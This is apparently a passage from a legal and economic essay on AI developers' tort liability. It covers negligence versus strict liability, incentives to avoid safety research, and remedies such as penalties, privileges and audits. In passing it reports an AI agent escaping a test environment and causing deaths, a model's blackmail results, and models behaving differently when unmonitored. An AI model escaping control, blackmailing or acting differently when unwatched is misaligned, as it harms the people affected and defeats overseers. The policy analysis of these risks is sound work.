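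After an AI disaster, hindsight would push jurors towards the pessimistic expert. This would help victims, and it may seem a useful correction for companies' temptation to neglect remote risks. But it would also undermine Ramakrishnan's argument about insolvency, which depends on careful developers expecting to win. In his example, the advanced regime is worth buying only if the developer then has a better than 60 percent chance of escaping liability. If juries found careful companies negligent as often as the participants found the city negligent, that chance would be about 43 percent, and the developer would choose the basic regime again. Real juries deliberate and hear both sides' lawyers, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how often they would do this.

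A written assessment from before the accident is the best protection against hindsight bias, because it gives the jury something to judge other than the outcome. In the test-escape case, the records from January support the families' case.

### Risks that no precaution removes

Even the comprehensive regime leaves a 0.1 percent chance of disaster. If the disaster happens, a developer that followed the regime was careful, so its victims recover nothing in negligence. Weil regards this as a fundamental gap. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that courts ask which further precaution a defendant should have taken, not whether it should have undertaken a dangerous activity at all. If the harm came from emergent behaviour that scientists cannot yet predict or prevent, no one can name a missing precaution, and negligence "has no purchase".

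The argument uses the distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A lorry driver who takes a longer route for the scenery puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call that negligent. Under negligence law, the driver pays only for accidents caused by careless driving. Under strict liability, the driver would pay for any accident on the extra miles, and so would take the longer route only if the view was worth the risk. Weil adds that negligence requires only well-established safety practices, whereas a developer that must pay for every harm has a reason to invent better ones.

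Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton*, Lord Reid said that if cricket "cannot be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk", nobody should play it there. Ramakrishnan argues that society accepts the risks of ordinary driving but has not accepted the release of AI systems that may do serious harm in ways their makers cannot prevent. A developer that told a jury it had released such a system because nobody could make it safer would risk punitive damages.

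Ramakrishnan is right that the law allows this claim, but it will not succeed in every case that worries Weil. Under the Hand formula, the burden of not releasing a model includes all the benefits people would lose. In the example, where the remaining expected harm is $200 million, releasing the model is negligent if it would bring its users $100 million in benefits, but reasonable if it would bring them $1 billion, in which case the victims of the rare disaster have no claim. A plaintiff would have to persuade a jury about both the harm and the benefits, and the benefits of a general-purpose model are large and hard to measure.

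Judges may also be unwilling to let juries decide. The *Restatement (Third)* recognises that when a plaintiff claims it was negligent merely to make a product, a judge may consider competing social interests and rule that there was no duty. It would be easier to sue over the release of one model, relying on that model's test results, than to argue that nobody should build such models.

Negligence law still does not make developers liable for harm from risks that were worth taking. Ramakrishnan thinks the law should leave this gap open, because AI developers receive only part of the benefit their systems bring and would withhold useful things if they had to pay for all the harm. For instance, a developer that had to pay whenever a user misused information about medicine doses would make its model refuse too many innocent questions. He notes that liability has probably driven some socially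 valuable vaccines off the market.

Weil would have governments reward those benefits directly through subsidies. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasons for refusing a particular kind of question, and that governments are unlikely to create subsidies precise enough to do so. His argument is persuasive for everyday products, where the same answer may help thousands of people and harm one. It is weaker for a catastrophe, because the victims include people who received no benefit and had no choice about the risk. Compensating them would also cost a careful developer little on average if the chance of disaster was tiny.

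### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts could close the gap themselves by treating the development of frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares it to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* imposes strict liability for an activity that is not in common usage and that creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Foreseeability therefore still matters, and a danger that nobody could have recognised does not qualify, much as in *Cambridge Water*.

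This is a problem for one argument for strict liability. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that strict liability suits some AI systems partly because their unpredictability makes harm hard to foresee. Under section 20, that is a reason to deny strict liability unless the plaintiff can show that the general danger was foreseeable, even though the details were not. Henson works mainly with the older six-factor test in the *Restatement (Second)*, and would have courts drop its factors about common usage and suitable location when they apply it to AI.

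Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models are clearly not in common usage, because they need enormous computing resources. If so, the dispute is about whether the risk remains highly significant despite reasonable care. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread to many developers, which would make the activity more common and weaken the case for strict liability. He adds that courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous products, such as handguns, strictly liable when the danger comes from how buyers use them. That objection matters less when a developer runs the model itself.

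The Hugging Face breach renewed the argument. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI creates a risk to computer systems that nobody can fully remove, and that under strict liability juries would not have to interpret new research to decide what care was reasonable. But Porcaro acknowledges that the doctrine has traditionally concerned injuries and property damage, not stolen data. Strict liability would also still require courts to estimate small probabilities, because a judge deciding whether the remaining risk is "highly significant" would face the same hundredfold disagreement as a jury deciding breach.

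The test-escape families would have trouble under section 20 for a different reason. They could show that the test was an unusual activity with foreseeable dangers. But their own experts say that a $2 million monitor would have stopped the agent within minutes. This evidence supports their negligence claim, but it also suggests that reasonable care would have removed most of the risk, which weakens their strict liability claim.

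Legislatures do not have to follow section 20. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The law would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Victims would have to prove foreseeability only if the developer had published its model's weights and the harm came from later uses or altered versions of the model.

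The 61 deaths in the test-escape case would fall short of the first threshold, but the disruption of nineteen hospitals would probably meet the last one. If the model was also large enough, the families could recover without proving that the developer should have foreseen anything. The law would do less to prevent the disaster if the developer could not pay. A developer worth $5 billion facing a $200 billion loss would still choose the basic regime, unless the law also required it to buy insurance or pay for near misses.

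## How liability affects research into a system's dangers

Under negligence law, a company may be safer from lawsuits if it never learns how dangerous its system is. Once its own staff have found a danger, it can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable, and a jury will ask what it did about the finding. Holding developers liable without proof of foreseeability would also ease this problem.

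In the test-escape case, the families' best evidence is the January test and the engineer's message about it. If the developer had skipped that test, its staff would not have seen agents misusing the software server, the engineer would probably have had nothing to report, and the families would have had to rely on published experiments and expert witnesses. The message could also support punitive damages, which go beyond compensation and require conscious disregard of a known risk or worse, because the head of research agreed with the warning and still postponed the monitor. A developer that had never looked for the danger might still be careless, but it would be much harder to accuse it of disregarding a known danger.

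Ramakrishnan expects this to make developers less willing to investigate. A company can cite its research as proof of care, but the same records help plaintiffs show that the system caused the injury and that the company knew of the risk. A bad result also gives the company a reason not to follow it up or tell anyone. He thinks the problem is worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, whose makers answer to federal agencies that can demand tests or disclosures. Most of the expertise on frontier models is also inside the companies that build them, so if they do not study how a model might evade human control, few other people can.

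### Immunity for ignorance

Legal scholars first made this argument about toxic products. In a typical case, a person encounters a chemical and falls ill decades later with a cancer that has many possible causes. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, pointed out that some of the uncertainty about the cause is unavoidable. Researchers are not allowed to deliberately expose people to a suspected poison, and ruling out a one-in-a-million risk in an animal experiment would take about six million rodents. But much of the uncertainty exists only because nobody has paid for an ordinary test.

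Courts require a plaintiff to produce scientific evidence that the product can cause the disease, so the injured person bears both kinds of uncertainty. The manufacturer is best placed to do the research that would provide this evidence, and it may be the only one that knows what the product contains. If the manufacturer does no such research, the claim usually fails, a result Wagner called "immunity for ignorance".

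She called the other half of the problem a "penalty for knowledge". A manufacturer that tests thoroughly can raise the state-of-the-art defence in many states, but the plaintiff usually chooses where to sue and may pick a state without that defence. Even where the defence exists, a jury may decide that the testing fell slightly short. The manufacturer then loses the defence, and the plaintiff can use the bad test results against it.

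Margaret Berger, an evidence scholar, reached a similar conclusion in the *Columbia Law Review* the same year. Ramakrishnan cites her explanation of why a corporation may rationally decide it is not in its interest "to test and disclose".

Wagner supported the theory with data on how little manufacturers knew. She reported that more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research available. The 43 little-studied chemicals she examined typically had ten to a thousand times as many patent mentions as toxicity studies, and the number of patents had almost no correlation (0.09) with the number of long-term animal studies. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) likewise reported that basic safety facts were missing for most of the important chemicals in American commerce.

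These figures show that companies did little testing, but not that tort law was the reason. Tests cost money, customers seldom know which products a company has tested, and regulators rarely demanded results. Wagner blamed markets and regulators as well as courts. Some companies may also have run tests and kept them private, though she thought widespread secret research unlikely because juries had punished companies caught doing it.

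Her argument is about diseases that appear long after exposure, and she accepted that causation is much easier to prove when an injury is immediate. This limits how far it applies to AI. When an agent breaks into a company's computers, it leaves traces the victim can find, as Hugging Face did, so a developer gains little immunity by not studying the danger. The argument applies better to slow and diffuse harms, such as a chatbot's effect on the mental health of users who already had problems.

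### Shavell's model

Steven Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) models a company's incentive to research the dangers of its activity. In the model, the company does not know how dangerous the activity is, but it can pay to find out before it decides how much care to take. The information is valuable because the company can then spend heavily on precautions only where the danger is real.

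Shavell found that strict liability gives the company the right incentive to find out about dangers. The company pays for all the harm it causes, so it gains from a test whenever society does. Under negligence, the incentive depends on what the court examines, according to the summary of the model in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014). The incentive can be right if the court considers both how much care the company took and whether it should have found out about the danger. If the court considers only what the company actually knew, the company will learn too little. Information can even have a negative value to the company, in which case it would refuse a free test.

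Negligence law can also encourage too much testing. Shavell and the economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that a company that meets the standard of care pays nothing for accidents that still happen. Learning how to meet the standard therefore benefits the company partly by shifting the cost of those accidents to victims.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release a product that has a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden danger. If the danger exists, it has a 5 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. A $2 million test would show for certain whether the danger exists, and a $20 million fix would remove it. The company can afford any damages award and cares only about money.

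If the danger exists, the expected harm is $50 million. Before testing, there is a one-in-ten chance that it exists, so the expected harm is $5 million and spending $20 million to fix the product would be wasteful. If the company tests the product and fixes it only when necessary, it spends $2 million plus a one-in-ten chance of spending $20 million, an average of $4 million. Testing therefore leaves society $1 million better off on average than doing nothing.

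| How the court judges the company | Expected cost if it does not test | Expected cost if it tests and fixes | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On what it knew | $0 | $4 million | Does not test |
| On what a test would have shown | $5 million | $4 million | Tests |
| On what a test would have shown, but plaintiffs can prove it only 30% of the time | $1.5 million | $4 million | Does not test |
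| Strict liability | $5 million | $4 million | Tests |

If the court considers only what the company knew, a company that has not tested is not negligent, because it knew only of a 10 percent chance of danger, which did not justify a $20 million fix. The victims then bear the whole loss. Making the test free would not lead the company to run it, because testing would still carry a 10 percent chance of having to pay for the fix.

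The second rule is the duty to test. The test and any fix would cut the total expected loss from $5 million to $4 million, so a reasonable company would have run the test. A company that skipped it is liable for harm from any danger the test would have revealed, which makes testing the cheaper choice.

That result depends on the plaintiffs persuading a jury of what would have happened in a test that nobody ran. If they succeed only 30 percent of the time, the company's expected cost of ignorance falls to $1.5 million, and the company again does better not to test. Testing is the better choice only if the plaintiffs succeed more than 80 percent of the time.

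Strict liability avoids this difficulty because plaintiffs don't have to show what the company should have known. But they must still prove that the product caused the injury. If they could do so only 30 percent of the time, the company's choice would be the same as in the third row. Wagner criticised Shavell's result for this reason, arguing that Shavell wrongly assumed victims have other sources of information they can use to win their cases.

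Punitive damages can discourage testing even when plaintiffs can prove everything. Suppose the fix only lowers the probability of the accident from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Testing is still worthwhile for society because it reduces the total expected cost from $5 million to $4.5 million. But if juries treated the test report as proof that the company had knowingly accepted the remaining risk, and awarded three times the loss, the company's expected cost would be $5.5 million with testing and $5 million without it.

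Insurance can have a similar effect. Bajtelsmit and Thistle showed that information can have negative value for a risk-averse company that can buy insurance. In the example, under strict liability, an untested company could buy full insurance for a fair premium of $5 million. If it tests, it will pay either $2 million or $22 million. The average is lower than the premium, but a cautious company may prefer the fixed amount. A frontier AI developer could easily absorb $22 million, but it might be more reluctant to test if the only fix was to withdraw its most profitable model.

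### Asbestos, tobacco and Meta

The best historical evidence comes from companies that controlled research they paid for. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of an asbestos company, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest manufacturer, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The next year, several asbestos companies agreed to fund animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York on condition that they could decide whether to publish the results. Plaintiffs' lawyers found the correspondence in the 1970s and used it to seek punitive damages.

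In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the major tobacco companies had suppressed research, partly to avoid liability to smokers. Victor DeNoble, who had studied nicotine addiction in rats for Philip Morris, told Congress in 1994 that the company had closed his laboratory in 1984 because its executives feared how his results would affect lawsuits.

These companies suppressed what they knew, whereas Wagner and Shavell were mainly concerned with companies that never find out. A decision not to study a danger is much harder to document, because it may leave no record. The asbestos letters also show that concealment can be very expensive, but the expense came forty years later, when most of the people who chose to conceal the danger had left.

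In September 2025 six current and former Meta employees told Congress and two federal agencies that the company had deleted or altered research on children's safety, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple Company Whistleblowers Expose Meta for Repeatedly Covering Up Dangers to Kids* (2025). The research covered virtual reality and other products, and some of it showed sexual harassment and grooming of children aged ten or younger. The researchers said Meta had told them to stop asking about harm. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports their claim that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed studies to "establish plausible deniability".

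Meta replied that it had never had a blanket ban on research about children under 13, and pointed to its studies of young people's safety. Sattizahn (2025), who had worked for Meta for six years, told senators that nobody had alleged a blanket ban. He said that Meta had erased the record of an interview in which a mother agreed to discuss what had happened to her child, because it was "too risky", and that privacy law had not required this. Eight days after the hearing, senators asked Meta for the research and for its rules on reviewing research proposals, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025).

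If the allegations are true, Meta's lawyers acted much as the theory predicts. But the researchers say that the screening began after Congress scrutinised Meta in 2021, so fear of publicity and regulation may have mattered at least as much as fear of damages.

### AI developers

There is little direct public evidence that AI developers have avoided safety research for fear of liability. The closest is the Reuters report, which OpenAI disputes, that the company's legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. The report concerns one disagreement about an accident that had already happened.

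Developers have also published much that could hurt them in court. Anthropic published its own model's blackmail results, and OpenAI's account of the July breach includes the alerts its staff misjudged. A company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits would have kept most of this private.

Published research offers less reassurance than it seems to, because it doesn't show which studies a developer chose not to run. A developer can also remain ignorant of a danger without deciding to. Anthropic, for example, did not learn of its models' April break-in until it reviewed its records in July, and nothing suggests that it delayed the review for legal reasons.

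Developers also formed their publishing habits before they faced many lawsuits. More than a dozen state attorneys general have now asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Lawyers who have to hand over such documents may well advise their clients to write fewer.

### Why a developer might test anyway

Liability can encourage developers to test their systems, most clearly because tests are the usual way to prove care. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had answered a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour by saying the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In every case, the developer said it had taken reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in the Raine case by pointing to its tests. A developer with no tests would have no such evidence to show a jury. The law professor Ryan Calo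 told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

Ignorance is also no defence where a company had a duty to test, as in the asbestos cases. The difficulty is proving causation (the third row of the table). Weil has argued that a plaintiff will struggle to show that a missing test would have prevented an injury, because the model is too opaque for anyone to trace how the injury happened. The developer might also have run the test and released the model anyway.

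Ramakrishnan answers that courts often accept weaker proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital negligently prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. By this reasoning, a plaintiff who proved that an AI developer had skipped an obvious test of whether its system encourages suicide would not need to prove what the test would have shown. The more willing courts are to reason this way, the closer the 30 percent in the example gets to the 80 percent at which testing pays.

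Concern for their reputation gives companies reasons both to test for dangers and to avoid testing. A lawsuit brings bad publicity, especially if it reveals an internal order to stop studying a danger. But an alarming test result also brings bad publicity, and sooner than a lawsuit would.

A frontier AI developer has a further reason to do research that reveals dangers, one that a chemical manufacturer lacks. It cannot sell a model without measuring what the model can do, and many of those measurements also reveal dangers. The developer in the test-escape incident was testing hacking skills to learn how capable its agent was. Developers are therefore unlikely to remain ignorant of dangerous abilities. They can more easily neglect research that has no commercial use, such as searching old records for break-ins or studying whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest nobody is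 monitoring it.

### Changing the incentive

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve the problem. A jury could still award punitive damages and larger sums for pain and suffering if it saw evidence of culpability, so a company's files could still be used against it. Strict liability could also make companies more reluctant to produce evidence about causation. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can log what each user does, and the logs may show that a criminal used that model. If it publishes the weights, the victims of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. A developer therefore has a reason to publish the weights, even though that is the riskier form of release. Under strict liability, it would no longer have to consider that a jury might find the release careless, as it must under negligence.

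Other remedies raise the cost of not knowing about a danger or lower the cost of knowing. The next table applies four of them to the hard case in the example, where plaintiffs can prove only 30 percent of the time what a test would have shown.

| Remedy | Expected cost if the company does not test | Lowest expected cost if it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million | $4 million | No test |
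| Triple damages for failing to investigate | $4.5 million | $4 million | Tests, and fixes any danger |
| Privilege that keeps test results out of court | $1.5 million | $3.5 million | No test |
| Immunity for companies that publish their results and fix what they find | $1.5 million | $4 million | No test |
| Legal duty to test, with a certain fine of $3 million | $4.5 million | $4 million | Tests, and fixes any danger |

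Ramakrishnan proposes **penalties for not investigating**. Legislatures would add extra damages when a developer loses a lawsuit and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harmful incident. Extra damages could also apply if the developer had not employed competent, independent outsiders to look for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, directors and officers who had not hired such outsiders would be personally liable, which would matter most when the company itself could not pay. In the example, the total award would have to be more than about 2.7 times the harm to make testing worthwhile. All these penalties apply only after a plaintiff has won, so they have no effect where the developer's ignorance defeats the claim.

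In 1997, Wagner and Berger proposed going further by relieving plaintiffs of some of the burden of proving causation when a manufacturer had not done basic research. That would make it much more expensive for a company to remain ignorant, but the company might then have to compensate people its product had not harmed. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2022) builds on a milder idea from the law professor Alexandra Lahav, the "knowledge remedy", under which a court could make a company pay for the missing research.

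**Evidentiary privileges** reduce the liability risk of investigating dangers, because plaintiffs cannot use certain documents in court. States protect hospitals' internal reviews of their doctors' work. Congress bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident reports in damages suits, although litigants can use its investigators' factual findings. A federal rule of evidence bars plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the defendant had been careless. A few courts have recognised a general privilege for companies' critical reviews of themselves, but most have declined to. No American statute appears to create a privilege for AI safety research.

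A developer can already claim attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential legal advice but not the underlying facts. That gives it a reason to route sensitive research through its lawyers, who may then decide which questions its researchers can ask.

The example suggests that a new privilege could do harm. Without one, a company that discovers the danger will pay $20 million for the fix, because its report would otherwise expose it to an expected $50 million in damages. With a privilege, plaintiffs again have only a 30 percent chance of proving their case, so the company leaves the danger in place at an expected cost of $15 million. A privilege helps only where the added liability from knowing about a danger is the main obstacle to research, as when juries punish a company for a small risk that it had reasonably accepted. In aviation and medicine, investigations are also mandatory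 whether or not the results are protected.

**Liability shields** offer immunity in return for disclosure. The main American proposal for AI is the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 and Congress has not passed. It would protect developers from certain claims over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish technical documentation about their models. They would remain liable for recklessness. The Environmental Protection Agency already reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, but its policy does not cover victims' claims.

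A shield is worth only as much as the liability it removes. In the hard case, the untested company expects to pay $1.5 million, so it would not spend $4 million in exchange for immunity. A shield would therefore work best for developers that already expect to lose in court. But if publishing a test result were enough to earn full immunity, a developer could announce a danger and leave it unfixed, and strangers such as the hospital patients could not act on the information.

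Of these remedies, only **required frameworks, incident reports and audits** are already law for frontier AI. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027, to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

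A duty to report incidents does not require a developer to look for them. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never reviews its records has nothing to report. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, showed how disclosure rules can reduce research. Customers benefit when companies have to disclose what they know about a product's risks, but companies learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results. The same tradeoff exists when companies are liable for negligence, and Polinsky and Shavell conclude that voluntary disclosure could sometimes be better for society. Under strict liability, companies do not mind revealing what they know, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure work equally well. Wagner (2004) similarly criticized environmental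 laws for not requiring companies to assess the harm they might cause and for imposing more regulation on those that do.

This drawback disappears if a company has to run the test as well as disclose the result. An inspector can also check whether a company ran a test far more easily than a jury can decide what a missing test would have shown. In the example, a fine for not testing would have to exceed $2.5 million to make the company test if plaintiffs won 30 percent of the time. If courts looked only at what the company knew, the fine would have to exceed $4 million. New York's $1 million would be too low in either case, and none of the three states requires specific tests. Developers write their own frameworks, and a developer worried about lawsuits has a reason to write vaguely, since a plaintiff can quote any promise it breaks.

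Audits come closest to solving this problem, because an outsider can notice what a developer has not examined. Ramakrishnan concludes that changes to liability probably cannot overcome the incentive to remain ignorant. He thinks legislators should require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and should give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do. If an auditor had asked the test-escape developer for its unresolved security warnings in February, a month before the patients died, the list would have included the engineer's message about the server.
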